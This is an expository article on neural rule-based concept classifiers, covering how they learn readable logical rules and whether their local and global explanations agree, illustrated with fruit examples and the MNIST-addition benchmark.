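# Local and global explanations in neural rule-based classifiers, and whether they agree

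## How a neural network can classify by rules

A neural rule-based classifier is a neural network that assigns an input to a class by evaluating a logical rule that a person can read. It first recognises simple properties of the input, using the same kind of arithmetic as an ordinary network, and then derives the label from those properties with a short formula such as "a banana is yellow and not round". An ordinary network uses arithmetic all the way to the label, and its intermediate numbers have no meaning that a reader could check. Some rule-based networks generate a new rule for every input, and others select a rule from a fixed list learned in training. A network can also do both, which gives two readable explanations of the same prediction that may differ.

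### From pixels to concepts to a class

Concepts are properties of the input, such as "yellow" or "the first digit is 3". A concept-based model predicts the class in two stages. First, a concept encoder, typically a deep network, takes the raw input and outputs a probability for each concept, such as 0.8 for "red". A task predictor then takes these probabilities and outputs the class. In the standard set-up, every training example has labels for both its concepts and its class, and training fits both stages to these labels.

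The design has practical advantages even without rules. In *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 works on such models, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) describe a photograph of a living room in which the encoder wrongly detects a bed, with strength 0.8. A user can set that value to 0 and get a corrected prediction without retraining anything. The user can also tell whether a mistake came from a wrong concept or from wrong reasoning over correct concepts, which an ordinary network does not allow.

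How much accuracy a model loses by using concepts depends on how strictly it keeps to them. In a concept bottleneck model, the strict form, the class depends on the input only through the concept values, so accuracy suffers if the task needs information that the concepts leave out. Debot and Marra, in *Integrating Local and Global Interpretability for Deep Concept-Based Reasoning Models*, distinguish this strict form from the wider class of concept-based models, in which the task predictor may also receive other information from the input. The distinction matters for rule-based networks because a network can evaluate its rule using only concepts and still use the whole image to arrive at the rule.

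The two-stage design does not by itself make the task predictor readable. In *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024) point out that the usual choices of predictor each have a drawback: a linear layer is too weak for complex tasks, a decision tree does not allow training by gradients, and a second neural network is as opaque as the first. Logical rules that a network can learn by gradients are an attempt to avoid all three drawbacks.

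### A rule as a list of roles

A rule here is a conjunction, that is, a list of conditions joined by "and", each of which is a concept or the negation of a concept. The running example comes from Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning*. Take the class "banana" and the concepts yellow, round and soft. A plausible rule is

banana ← yellow ∧ ¬round

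where ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and the arrow means "if". Softness does not appear, because bananas can be soft or hard.

Debot, Giannini and colleagues encode such a rule by giving each concept a role, so that a network can produce it. The role is positive (P) if the rule requires the concept to be true, negative (N) if the rule requires it to be false, and irrelevant (I) if the rule leaves it out. The banana rule is then yellow = P, round = N, soft = I. Every list of roles corresponds to exactly one conjunction, so three concepts allow 3³ = 27 rules, and 20 concepts about 3.5 billion. A class that no single conjunction can describe needs several rules joined by "or".

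### Three ways to evaluate the same rule

Suppose the fruit on the table is yellow, soft and not round. With true/false values, evaluating the rule is ordinary logic. The rule requires yellow to be true and round to be false, and both conditions are met. Soft is irrelevant, so its condition counts as true whether or not the fruit is soft. All the conditions hold, so the rule outputs "banana".

A concept encoder rarely gives clean values, though. Let it output 0.9 for yellow, 0.2 for round and 0.7 for soft. Under the probabilistic reading, each concept contributes one factor: its probability if its role is positive, one minus its probability if its role is negative, and 1 if it is irrelevant. The value of the rule is the product,

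0.9 × (1 − 0.2) × 1 = 0.72,

which is the probability that all the conditions hold, on the assumption that the concepts are independent of one another given the image.

Fuzzy logic treats the same numbers as degrees of truth: the fruit is yellow to degree 0.9. Negation is again one minus the value, but "and" can take several forms. Barbiero and colleagues used the Gödel form in their experiments, in which a conjunction is as true as its least true part. The fruit is then a banana to degree min(0.9, 0.8, 1) = 0.8. (Multiplication is also a legitimate fuzzy "and", so the word "fuzzy" alone does not settle which formula a model uses.)

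The choice hardly matters for this fruit, but it can change the class of a less clear image. If the encoder outputs 0.6 for yellow and 0.4 for round, the product is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and the minimum is 0.6. With a cut-off of 0.5, the rule rejects the banana if it uses the product but accepts it if it uses the minimum. Long rules widen the difference. Twenty conditions that each hold with value 0.95 have a minimum of 0.95 and a product of about 0.36.

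The classifier can also round the concept values before evaluating the rule, which turns 0.6 and 0.4 into "yellow" and "not round" and gives a plain "true". Debot, Giannini and colleagues did this in their experiments, with a threshold of 50%, because rounding leaves much less room for leakage. Leakage occurs when an encoder stores information about the class in the exact probability of a concept, so that 0.61 and 0.67 for "yellow" lead to different classes for reasons unrelated to colour.

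### Soft rules in training, and what rounding can change

The roles raise a harder problem because each is one of three labels, and neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent. This method computes how much the error would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error. A slight change in a weight almost never turns one label into another, such as P into I, so the error stays the same, the gradient is zero, and training has no direction to follow.

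The usual way out is to make the roles soft. During training each concept has a probability for each role, and its contribution to the rule is a weighted mixture,

p(I) + p(P) · c + p(N) · (1 − c),

where c is the value of the concept. The rule's value is the product of these terms over all concepts. It changes smoothly with the weights, and gradient descent can gradually shift the probabilities towards whichever role fits the data.

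A person cannot read a rule in which *round* is 55% irrelevant and 45% negative. After training, Debot, Giannini and colleagues therefore replace each feature's distribution with its most likely role. This gives a proper rule, but a different function from the probabilistic one. Suppose *yellow* is certainly positive, *round* is irrelevant with probability 0.55 and negative with probability 0.45, and *soft* is irrelevant with probability 0.55 and positive with probability 0.45. For a fruit that is yellow, round and hard, the probabilistic rule gives 1 × 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.30, and rejects it. Rounding turns the rule into *banana ← yellow*, which accepts the fruit with value 1.

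The best measurements of the accuracy lost in rounding come from a related architecture, the differentiable logic gate network. Each of its neurons takes two inputs and learns which of the 16 possible two-input logic functions to apply to them. During training, the neuron outputs a weighted mixture of all 16, with "a and b" softened to a · b. Afterwards it keeps only the function with the largest weight. *Mind the Gap* (Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) reports that this step lowers accuracy by about 3% on the same data, in experiments on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs. The loss was low on simpler sets such as MNIST, which consists of handwritten digits. These networks are also far larger than a rule over a few dozen concepts (the default one was 12 layers deep and 256,000 neurons wide), so the figure shows that rounding can reduce accuracy but not how much accuracy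 a concept-based model would lose.

*Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) gives a small example in which a neuron's largest weight is the wrong one to keep. The neuron gives weight 0.4 to "output A", 0.3 to "output B" and 0.3 to "A or B". On the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) it outputs 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1, which is closest to "A or B". Rounding picks "output A" because it has the largest weight, and the output for (0,1) drops from 0.6 to 0.

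Rounding can make a network worse even when its weights are nearly certain. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Gerlach, 2026) proves that there are networks of growing size whose soft version is the best possible and whose gates are all arbitrarily close to certain, but which after rounding are worse than the best hard-gate network by a fixed amount. The theorem does not show that such cases are common. The conjunctions of a concept-based model can show a similar effect. If each of 20 concepts is irrelevant with probability 0.95, and the remaining 0.05 belongs to a role that the input contradicts, the soft rule has value 0.36 and the rounded rule has value 1. Gerlach also notes that the rounded model is sometimes better than the soft one.

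Debot, Giannini and colleagues report that the role distributions in their concept-based model are typically crisp by the end of training. They also test the model after rounding, so their accuracy figures describe the rules a person would read. Other designs round during training. With a straight-through estimator, the network computes its output from the rounded values but computes its gradients as if it had not rounded them. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) describes a later rule-based concept model that uses this method for its discrete steps. The mismatch that rounding can cause is a general problem. *Compact Rule-Based Classifier Learning via Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that the most common approaches to learning rules by gradients pair a continuous model with a discrete one, and that keeping the two alike is especially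 hard when the models are large.

### Rules inside the network and rules extracted from it

Other research looks for rules in a trained network without changing it. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, call such methods passive, and call a method active if it changes the architecture or training to make the network easier to interpret. Rule-based concept models are active.

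In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) present a recent passive method. They trained a small ordinary network on medical data, then ran a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines candidate rule sets and keeps the best. Each candidate's score was the share of data points on which it gave the same output as the network. In a test on a breast cancer dataset, the network's training data covered the middle 80% of the distribution. The network classified 100% of the held-out typical cases correctly, and the extracted rules 94.7%. On the unusual cases from the tails, the rules did better, classifying 90.9% correctly compared with the network's 75.9%.

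The second result is more useful for building an accurate classifier than for understanding the network. Two classifiers whose accuracies differ by 15 percentage points must give different outputs on at least 15% of the cases. In those cases, the extracted rules cannot explain the network's output because they produce a different one.

This particular gap cannot arise with a built-in rule, provided that the reader sees the same rounded rule that the network evaluates, because the value of the rule is the prediction. However, this guarantee covers only the step from concepts to class, not how the encoder arrived at "yellow" or why the network evaluated this rule instead of another.

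### The MNIST-addition benchmark

The most important benchmark for comparing such rules is MNIST-addition, which Barbiero and colleagues describe as a standard test for systems that combine neural networks with logic. The input is a pair of images, each showing one handwritten digit, and the task is to predict the sum of the two digits. Debot, Giannini and colleagues used a version with 30,000 training pairs and 5,000 test pairs.

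Each of the two images has ten concepts, one for each digit from 0 to 9, and exactly two of the 20 concepts are true for any input. The possible sums run from 0 to 18, and the model treats each as a separate yes/no task, such as "is the sum 0?", so exactly one of the 19 tasks has the answer "yes". A model that always answered "no" would be right on 18 of 19 tasks, or almost 95% of the time, but would never identify a sum. Debot, Giannini and colleagues therefore count an input as correct only if all of its answers are correct. By that measure, a concept bottleneck model with a linear task predictor scored 0%, and one with a small neural network instead scored 97.4%. Removing the concepts for the digits 0 and 1 left the bottleneck incomplete and reduced the second model's accuracy to 72.5%.

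The benchmark is appealing largely because the correct rules are known in advance. The sum 3 can arise as 0+3, 1+2, 2+1 or 3+0, and each pair needs its own rule, because a conjunction that admitted two different pairs would also admit a pair with another sum. There are 100 pairs of digits, so the rules must cover 100 cases. In the full form of a rule, no concept is irrelevant. For 1+2, the concepts "the first digit is 1" and "the second digit is 2" are positive and the other 18 are negative.

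Rules other than the full form can also be correct. Since each image shows exactly one digit, "the first digit is 1" excludes the other nine, and the output is the same whether a rule marks them as negative or as irrelevant. That leaves 2⁹ = 512 ways to single out the digit 1 in the first image, plus one more that marks "1" as irrelevant and negates all the others. The same holds for the second image, so 513 × 513 = 263,169 different lists of roles are true for the pair 1+2 and for no other pair. Two rules for the same sum can therefore look quite different and still always give the same answer.

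## Explaining one prediction and explaining the whole model

A local explanation accounts for a model's output on one particular input, such as why it classified a certain fruit as a banana. A global explanation accounts for how the model produces its outputs across all inputs. Takemura and Inoue (2024), in *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods*, expect the two to interest different readers. People who design a system for detecting credit problems or illnesses need to know how it works overall, while the people assessed with it are more likely to care about their own result.

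Whether a global explanation is stronger than a local one depends on what counts as an explanation, which researchers have defined precisely in several ways. The global explanation seems stronger because someone who understands the whole model should also understand each of its decisions.

### A simple model that imitates the classifier

One definition works for any classifier, including one whose inner workings nobody can read. Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, trained neural networks to predict which recipes a person prefers, then used a logic-based learner to find readable theories that imitate the networks. Let f be the classifier, A a region of the input space, and T a candidate from some class of readable models. An error measure L(T, f, A) states how badly T imitates f on A, and a complexity measure Ω(T) might count the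 rules in T. Then T explains f on A if

L(T, f, A) ≤ inf L(T′, f, A) + ε  and  Ω(T) ≤ κ,

where the infimum runs over all candidates T′, and ε and κ are limits that the user picks. In words, T imitates f almost as well as any candidate could, and it is simple enough to read.

Local and global explanations differ only in the region they cover. A local explanation of the input x\* covers a ball around x\*, meaning all inputs within some distance r of it. A global explanation covers the whole relevant region, for example all the inputs on which people intend to use the classifier.

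The definition compares T only with the best available candidate, so if every candidate approximates f badly, the least bad one still qualifies, provided it is simple. A reader therefore also needs to know the explanation's fidelity, which is how often its output matches the model's.

Under this definition, a global explanation need not yield a local one. Suppose the relevant region holds 1,000 fruits and T gives the same answer as f on 990 of them, for a fidelity of 99%. The ten exceptions might all be small green bananas. In a ball that contains only those ten, T differs from f every time, so it doesn't explain f's prediction for the banana at the centre. A global explanation is guaranteed to yield local ones only if T matches f on the entire region, because then it also matches f on every ball inside it.

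### The rule that the network evaluates

A rule-based network's own computation includes a readable rule, so explaining it does not require a second model that imitates it. The local explanation is the rule the network evaluates for the input, and the global explanation is the full set of rules it can evaluate.

These definitions differ from the imitation version in coverage as well as accuracy. The evaluated rule always matches the model's output, which an imitation may not, but it may cover only one input, while an imitation on a ball also covers the input's neighbours. In a network that generates a new rule for every input, such as the Deep Concept Reasoner, a second photograph of the same fruit could produce a different rule. The imitation can be used to predict, possibly wrongly, what would happen if the fruit were rounder. The evaluated rule can be used for this only if the network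 would still apply it to the rounder fruit.

The two global versions also differ, because a global imitation is itself a classifier, while a set of possible rules can classify inputs only once something determines which rule applies. Suppose a set has only two rules, *banana ← yellow ∧ ¬round* and *banana ← soft*, and the network evaluates one of them for each fruit. A long, hard, yellow fruit is a banana under the first rule but not under the second. The Concept-based Memory Reasoner uses a neural network to choose the rule, so its list of rules limits how the model can classify an input but does not by itself determine the class.

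### Getting a local explanation out of a global one

The claim that global explanations are stronger than local ones is best supported by a model whose rules come with a readable procedure for applying them. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) calls a function interpretable to a user if the user reaches the same result as the function when given the same input. The function is completely interpretable if this holds for every input and partially interpretable if it holds for some. The claim is trivially true under this definition, but a local explanation should also give a reason for the result, which can be harder to find than the result itself.

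Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, call a set of features a sufficient reason for a prediction if fixing those features at their current values fixes the output, whatever values the others take. For the rule *banana ← yellow ∧ ¬round* and a long yellow fruit, the features yellow (true) and round (false) form a sufficient reason. A sufficient reason is minimal if, after removing any feature from it, the remaining features no longer fix the output.

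Suppose a decision tree sorts fruit into "eat now" and "keep". It first tests whether the fruit is round and sends all round fruit to "eat now". It then tests whether the remaining fruit is soft, and sends soft fruit to "eat now" and hard fruit to "keep". A soft banana follows the path "not round, soft", and this path is the local explanation. Each input follows exactly one path, so a reader who has the tree has the local explanation of every prediction.

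Even here, the path gives a longer reason than necessary. The tree sends all soft fruit to "eat now", round or not, so softness alone is sufficient. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2024) gives a procedure that starts from a sufficient set of features and tries removing them one at a time. In this case it removes "round", because softness still guarantees "eat now", and then keeps "soft", because without it nothing guarantees the class. The path correctly records what the tree tested, but it includes the test for roundness, whose result made no difference.

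**An ordered rule list.** In a decision list, the first rule whose conditions hold decides the class. Consider this one:

1. If round, then not a banana.
2. If not yellow, then not a banana.
3. If soft, then a banana.
4. Otherwise, not a banana.

Rule 3 classifies a long, soft, yellow fruit. On its own, the rule is *banana ← soft*, which would also classify a ripe tomato as a banana. Rule 3 applied only because rules 1 and 2 had failed, so the full local explanation is *banana ← ¬round ∧ yellow ∧ soft*. A reader can always build this explanation by taking the conditions of the deciding rule and adding, for each earlier rule with a different class, the negation of one condition that failed. Earlier rules with the same class do not matter, because the output would be the same if they applied. A decision by the fiftieth rule may need up to 49 extra conditions. If an earlier rule failed on two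 conditions, either can be used, so there can be several correct explanations.

**An unordered set with overlapping rules.** Suppose the model answers "banana" if at least one of two rules holds, and "not a banana" otherwise:

banana ← yellow ∧ ¬round
banana ← soft ∧ ¬round

A long, soft, yellow fruit satisfies both rules. Each rule is a sufficient reason for the prediction, so deleting either one would leave the prediction unchanged. The reader therefore has two local explanations, and the model provides no basis for choosing one as the real one. A long, hard, green fruit satisfies neither rule. It is not classified as a banana because it is neither yellow nor soft, but that conjunction is not a rule in the set. If overlapping rules imply different classes, the model also needs a way to resolve the conflict, and the local explanation has to include it.

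Tree ensembles combine the outputs of many decision trees and contain large numbers of overlapping rules. Takemura and Inoue's method selects a small set of these rules as an explanation. For a global explanation it selects from all the rules in the ensemble, and for a local one only from those relevant to the input. Because the global explanation is only a selection, and is drawn from a different set of rules, it can leave out a rule that explains one person's result.

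*Rule Generation for Classification* (Lumadjeng, Röber and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier in which every rule has a learned weight, and the prediction is the weighted combination of the rules that cover the input. For example, suppose "yellow" gives 2 points for banana, "not round" gives 2 points for banana, and "soft" gives 3 points against, and the model answers "banana" if the total is above zero. The long, soft, yellow fruit gets 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, so the model classifies it as a banana. No single rule explains this prediction, because neither rule in favour would outweigh the rule against on its own. A full local explanation has to list all three rules and their weights.

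The sufficient reason is shorter. A fruit that is yellow and not round scores 1 when soft and 4 when hard, so the model classifies it as a banana either way. The local explanation is then the familiar *banana ← yellow ∧ ¬round*. The model contains no such rule, but a reader can derive it from the weights.

The claim therefore holds in all four cases, but in a weaker form. An exact and complete global description determines every local explanation, but it may not identify a single rule, and when it does, that rule may not be the whole reason for the prediction, so the reader still has to work the reason out.

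### How hard the explanations are to compute

Finding the smallest sufficient reason for a prediction can take a great deal of computation, while reading off the path or rule that the model used takes almost none. Bassan and colleagues compared finding the smallest sufficient reason with its global counterpart, in which one set of features must be a sufficient reason for every input. In the voting example, that set is yellow, round and soft. It includes softness, which makes no difference to a long yellow fruit, because a round yellow fruit scores 2 points if hard and −1 if soft.

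They proved that a computer can find the smallest global set for a decision tree in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the tree's size. Finding the smallest local set is NP-complete, so there is almost certainly no polynomial-time algorithm for it. The local task is also harder than the global one for neural networks. For linear models, which compare a weighted sum with a threshold, the local task takes polynomial time and the global task is coNP-complete, which is about as hard as NP-complete.

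The smallest global sufficient set consists of exactly the features that can ever change the class. There is therefore only one, and for a tree a computer can find it by checking the features one by one. Explaining a single prediction of a tree is harder because the prediction can have exponentially many minimal sufficient reasons, and finding the smallest means searching among them. In a linear model, the local search is easy because one can take the largest contributions first and stop when the rest cannot reverse the result. The global question is hard because a feature with a small weight matters only if some combination of the others brings the sum close to the threshold.

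The global set is easier to find in a tree partly because it leaves out so much information. For the voting classifier, it shows that yellow, round and soft can all matter, but not that yellow and round are enough to determine the prediction for the banana on the table.

Rule sets look simpler than trees but are in some respects harder to explain. In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) trace much of the difficulty to checking whether a model gives every input the same class. Looking at the leaves is enough for a tree without impossible paths, but an unordered rule set requires determining whether the rules together cover every combination of features, which is a classic hard problem. They also study explanations that identify which features would have to change to alter the class, and show that for rule sets and rule lists, looking only for small explanations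 of this kind probably does not make the search efficient.

(The word "global" has another meaning in their paper. A global explanation there is a pattern that guarantees a class, such as "yellow and not round" for banana, and any path to a "banana" leaf of a tree is one. For Bassan and colleagues it is a set of features that settles the class of every input.)

*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) relaxes the requirement from certainty to probability. The local relevance of a set of features is the probability that a random input with the same values for those features gets the same class as the input being explained. Global relevance is the average of this over all inputs. If the eight possible fruits in the voting example are equally likely, the features yellow and round have a local relevance of 1 for our banana but only 0.5 for a round yellow fruit,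 and their global relevance is 0.75. A set of features can therefore have a fairly high global relevance and still be no better than chance at explaining some inputs.

Koriche and Bounia prove that an algorithm can efficiently find a near-optimal global set if the set is small, the features have few values and the required accuracy is moderate, even when it can only query the classifier. They cite earlier results showing that the local version is hard for trees and neural networks, and hard even to approximate. Their algorithm assumes that the features are independent and that every combination can occur. MNIST-addition breaks both assumptions, since an image that shows a 1 cannot also show a 7.

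That restriction also changes what counts as a sufficient reason. In the full rule for the pair 1+2, the 18 negated concepts are redundant only because each image shows exactly one digit. If every combination of concepts could occur, a sufficient reason would have to include all 20. Fossemò and colleagues' definition allows for this by including a relevant region, which the basic definition lacks.

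The hardness results concern the worst case as models grow. With 20 concepts there are about a million combinations, and a computer can try them all. With several hundred concepts it can't, so the difference in difficulty between reading a rule and finding the smallest reason starts to matter in practice.

### Networks that reduce to one set of rules

Some neural networks are designed so that a fixed set of rules can replace them after training. If the replacement is exact, the network has a global explanation of the kind in the four cases above. Neural DNF models and TT-rules show how close to exact the replacement is in practice.

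A neural DNF model learns conjunctions and joins them by "or", a form that logicians call disjunctive normal form. Baugh, Cingillioglu and Russo, in *Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks*, build it from layers whose output is

y = tanh(Σ wᵢxᵢ + β), with β = δ(max|wᵢ| − Σ|wᵢ|),

where each input xᵢ is 1 for true and −1 for false. With δ = 1 the layer acts as "and". Let the weights be 6 for yellow, −6 for round and 0 for soft, so that β = 6 − 12 = −6. A long yellow fruit gives 6 + 6 − 6 = 6, and tanh 6 is almost exactly 1, or true. A round yellow fruit gives 6 − 6 − 6 = −6, or false. With δ = −1, β becomes +6, one satisfied condition is enough, and the layer acts as "or".

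Training produces weights of all sizes. To get rules, Baugh and colleagues remove the weights that contribute little, retrain the rest, and then set every weight above some threshold to 6 or −6. The remaining connections are the rules.

Rules can assign more than one class to the same input. An ordinary classifier picks the class with the highest score, even if other scores are also high, whereas rules make each class either true or false. Baugh and colleagues give the example of raw scores −2, 1.5 and 3, which tanh turns into −0.964, 0.905 and 0.995. The third class clearly has the highest score, but the second also counts as true. To address this, their neural DNF-EO (for "exactly one") adds a layer during training that makes each class depend on all the others being false, then removes the layer afterwards.

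Baugh and colleagues tested it on a dataset of bird photographs with up to 200 species, using human annotations of features such as bill shape instead of the images. The trained network performed perfectly for every number of species, always predicting exactly one class. The extracted rules performed as well as the network for up to 20 species, but did worse from 25 onward, and the gap widened as species were added. The researchers attribute this to the thresholding step, which fails to keep the classes mutually exclusive when there are many.

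The test was easier than it sounds because the preprocessing gave every bird of a species identical features, even in the test data. The network only had to tell apart up to 200 fixed lists of features. The extracted rules still failed at 25 species, and from that point on they no longer reliably describe what the network does. This is a poor sign for harder data.

On a second dataset, of space shuttle reports that can each have several labels, the extracted rules were faithful to the network and performed about as well, but training had already made the network worse than an ordinary one. With 22 labels, it reached a macro F1 score of around 0.45 while the pressure towards logical behaviour was weak, compared with 0.545 for an ordinary network. (Macro F1 runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed labels against false ones.) As the pressure increased, the score fell and did not recover.

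TT-rules derives its rules differently, from truth tables. In *Neural Network-Based Rule Models with Truth Tables*, Benamira, Guérand and colleagues (2023) restrict each filter, a small unit that the network applies to successive groups of inputs, to at most nine true-or-false inputs. These have at most 2⁹ = 512 combinations, so whatever happens inside the filter, a computer can try them all, write down the truth table and turn it into a formula. In the paper's example, a filter with four inputs outputs "true" only if the last input is true and the other three are false. Applied to the features "went to university", "married", "born in the US" and "born in the UK", it becomes the rule "born in the UK, not born in the US, not married and did not go to university". Nobody in the example is born in both countries, so "not born in the US" can be dropped. The model then combines the resulting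 rules by weighted vote, as in the voting example above.

Benamira and colleagues claim that this gives "global and exact interpretability". The claim holds for the rules before the last step of the method, because they compute the same function as the network. The last step reduces the number of rules by merging filters whose outputs are nearly the same or nearly opposite. After all the simplification, accuracy fell from 84.6% to 84.2% on Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, and from 57.4% to 56.5% on a diabetes dataset. On Compas, a criminal justice dataset, it stayed at 66.4%. Comparing accuracies does not show how often the shortened rules and the original network give the same output. Anyone who uses the shortened rules as the classifier has an exact explanation of that classifier, but not of the original network.

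Their Adult example also shows that a global explanation can reveal something local ones may miss. One of the four learned rules counts against a high income if the person was born in Peru, Mexico or Nicaragua. Benamira and colleagues conclude that the model would probably do badly in South America. A person born in the US never satisfies that rule, so a local explanation that listed only satisfied rules would omit it. An auditor who read only explanations for people born in the US would have no reason to suspect that the rule existed.

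### Few rules in total or few rules per input

Four rules are easy to read, but the more accurate versions of TT-rules are much larger, and even a global, exact explanation can be too long for anyone to read. The larger version has about 288 rules on Adult and about 807 on HELOC, a credit dataset. Benamira and colleagues report 9,472 rules for one DNA dataset. They left out a rival method there because they considered some 20,000 graphs "barely interpretable", but it is not obvious that thousands of rules are much easier to interpret.

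Lumadjeng and colleagues point out that the total number of rules is the right measure only for global interpretability. For local interpretability, they suggest the average number of rules per input. A rejected loan applicant wants to know which rules led to the rejection, and perhaps what to change, not how many rules the bank has for other people. Lumadjeng and colleagues argue that earlier work usually overlooked this distinction and assumed that fewer rules make a model more interpretable in every sense.

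A model with fewer rules in total can need more rules to explain one prediction. MNIST-addition needs at least 100 rules, but only one of them holds for any given input. The smaller version of TT-rules has only about 13 rules on Compas, but explaining one prediction may require adding up the votes of several. Most people who wanted to check a single sum would prefer the 100 rules for addition, even though TT-rules is simpler by total count.

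Rules per input is also an imperfect measure. It counts a decision by the fiftieth rule of an ordered list as one rule, although the explanation may also depend on the 49 rules before it. A network that generates a new rule for every input gets the best possible score because it evaluates one rule per class each time, even though it could generate billions of different rules from 20 concepts.

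## Networks that write a new rule for each input

Barbiero and colleagues introduced the Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR) in 2023 to get the accuracy of concept embeddings while keeping predictions readable. It generates a rule for each input and class. For each concept, the encoder produces a value between 0 and 1 and an embedding, which is a vector such as [2.3, 0.3, −3.5, …]. The embedding can hold more information about the image than the single value does, but a person cannot interpret its individual numbers. DCR uses the embeddings to build the rule and the values between 0 and 1 to evaluate it.

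### How DCR builds and evaluates a rule

For each class, DCR has two small neural networks, φ and ψ. Both take the embedding of one concept and output a number between 0 and 1. φ gives the concept's sign, which is 1 if the rule should contain the concept itself and 0 if it should contain the negation. ψ gives its relevance, which is 1 if the concept belongs in the rule and 0 if it does not. The concept's role is therefore "irrelevant" if ψ = 0, positive if ψ = 1 and φ = 1, and negative if ψ = 1 and φ = 0.

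Write φᵢ and ψᵢ for the two outputs for concept i, and cᵢ for the concept's value. The prediction is

banana ⇔ ⋀ᵢ ( ¬ψᵢ ∨ (φᵢ ⇔ cᵢ) ),

where ∨ means "or", ⇔ means "has the same truth value as", and ⋀ᵢ joins the brackets for all the concepts by "and". The part φᵢ ⇔ cᵢ checks whether the concept is present or absent as the rule requires. The part ¬ψᵢ makes the whole bracket true if the concept is irrelevant.

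Barbiero and colleagues work through a fruit that is soft, not round and yellow. Let the signs for soft, round and yellow be 0, 0 and 1, and the relevances 0, 1 and 1. Then:

- soft: ¬0 ∨ (0 ⇔ 1) = 1 ∨ 0 = 1
- round: ¬1 ∨ (0 ⇔ 0) = 0 ∨ 1 = 1
- yellow: ¬1 ∨ (1 ⇔ 1) = 0 ∨ 1 = 1

All three brackets are true, so the fruit is a banana, and the rule is *banana ← yellow ∧ ¬round*. The sign for "soft" was wrong for this fruit, but that made no difference because its relevance was 0.

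During training all these numbers are fractions. In Gödel logic, where "and" takes the minimum, "or" takes the maximum, and φ ⇔ c becomes min(max(1 − φ, c), max(1 − c, φ)). With the same signs and relevances, the less certain fruit from before, with 0.2 for round, again gets 0.8. If the sign for round were 0.3 instead of 0, its bracket would fall to min(0.7, 0.8) = 0.7, and so would the output. Because the output responds to such changes, gradient descent can train φ, ψ and the concept encoder together. (Debot and Marra later built a probabilistic variant, in which a single three-way choice of role replaces φ and ψ.)

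### The temperature and the length of a rule

People find short rules easier to read, so DCR makes the concepts compete for a place in the rule. A network gives each concept a score, and a softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. Let γᵢ be the logarithm of concept i's share. The relevance is

ψᵢ = σ( γᵢ − τ · mean(γ) ),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and gives more than 0.5 when its input is positive. The user sets τ, the temperature. The logarithms are all negative, so raising τ raises every relevance and makes the rule longer.

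Suppose the shares are 0.6 for yellow, 0.3 for round and 0.1 for soft, and that φ gives yellow and soft a positive sign and round a negative one. A concept enters the readable rule if its relevance is above 0.5. The same shares then produce a different rule at each of three temperatures:

| Temperature τ | ψ for yellow | ψ for round | ψ for soft | Rule for "banana" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.16 | yellow |
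| 1 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.28 | yellow ∧ ¬round |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.59 | yellow ∧ ¬round ∧ soft |

There is a point beyond which the competition stops. If τ is at least as large as the number of concepts, every relevance is above 0.5, because no single γ can be further below zero than all of them added together. Barbiero and colleagues used τ = 100 on their artificial tasks, which have only two or three concepts. By the formula, every rule on those tasks had to contain every concept, and the average lengths they report are indeed exactly 2 and 3. (The formula does not explain the shorter rules they report on two other datasets at the same temperature, so the software may have used a different cut-off there.)

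### Many rules fit the same input

Eight of the 27 possible rules over three concepts are true for the soft, yellow fruit that is not round. Each concept can be irrelevant or have the sign that matches the fruit, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 rules. They include *yellow*, *¬round*, *yellow ∧ ¬round* and the empty rule, which is true for everything. With 20 concepts, more than a million rules are true for any input.

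Training for accuracy does not favor any of these rules, since they all give the right answer. Debot and Marra describe this freedom as a notable issue with DCR and attribute it to the network's ability to generate a distinct rule for each input. In a decision tree, *yellow* would be a poor rule for bananas because it would also classify lemons as bananas. In DCR, the same rule causes no errors as long as the network generates a different one when the input is a lemon.

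In an extreme case, the network could generate the empty rule for every banana and a false rule for every other fruit. It would be perfectly accurate, and each prediction would still come from evaluating a readable rule. But φ and ψ, which nobody can read, would determine every prediction.

Debot and Marra show how much the rules can vary at almost the same accuracy. They trained DCR on MNIST-addition at temperatures of 0.1, 1 and 10. Accuracy on the training data was 96.3%, 95.4% and 96.9%. The rules for the sum 3, however, had little in common:

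- At τ = 0.1, one of the rules was "the first digit is not 7", which is true of 90 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. Only four pairs add up to 3.
- At τ = 1, there were 25 different rules. One consisted of fifteen negations, which together leave 0, 7 or 9 as the first digit and 3 or 4 as the second. Only one of those six pairs adds up to 3.
- At τ = 10, there were four rules, one for each correct pair, and all were right.

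The accuracies alone give a user no reason to prefer the third setting. Debot and Marra conclude that someone has to read the rules and already know what a meaningful rule for the task looks like. That is a serious drawback if the rules are meant to tell people something they don't know.

The formula for relevance also suggests why τ = 10 worked so well. With 20 concepts, a concept's relevance can fall below 0.5 at this temperature only if its γ is more than half of the total. This can be true of at most one concept, so every rule contains at least 19 of the 20. When all 20 are relevant, the only rule that is true for a given input is the list of that input's own concept values. The high temperature therefore removes the ambiguity by making the rule a description of the input.

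On MNIST-addition such a description happens to be a correct rule, but for fruit it would be less useful. A soft banana would get *banana ← yellow ∧ ¬round ∧ soft*, a hard one would get the same rule with *¬soft*, and a reader who saw either rule alone would wrongly conclude that softness matters.

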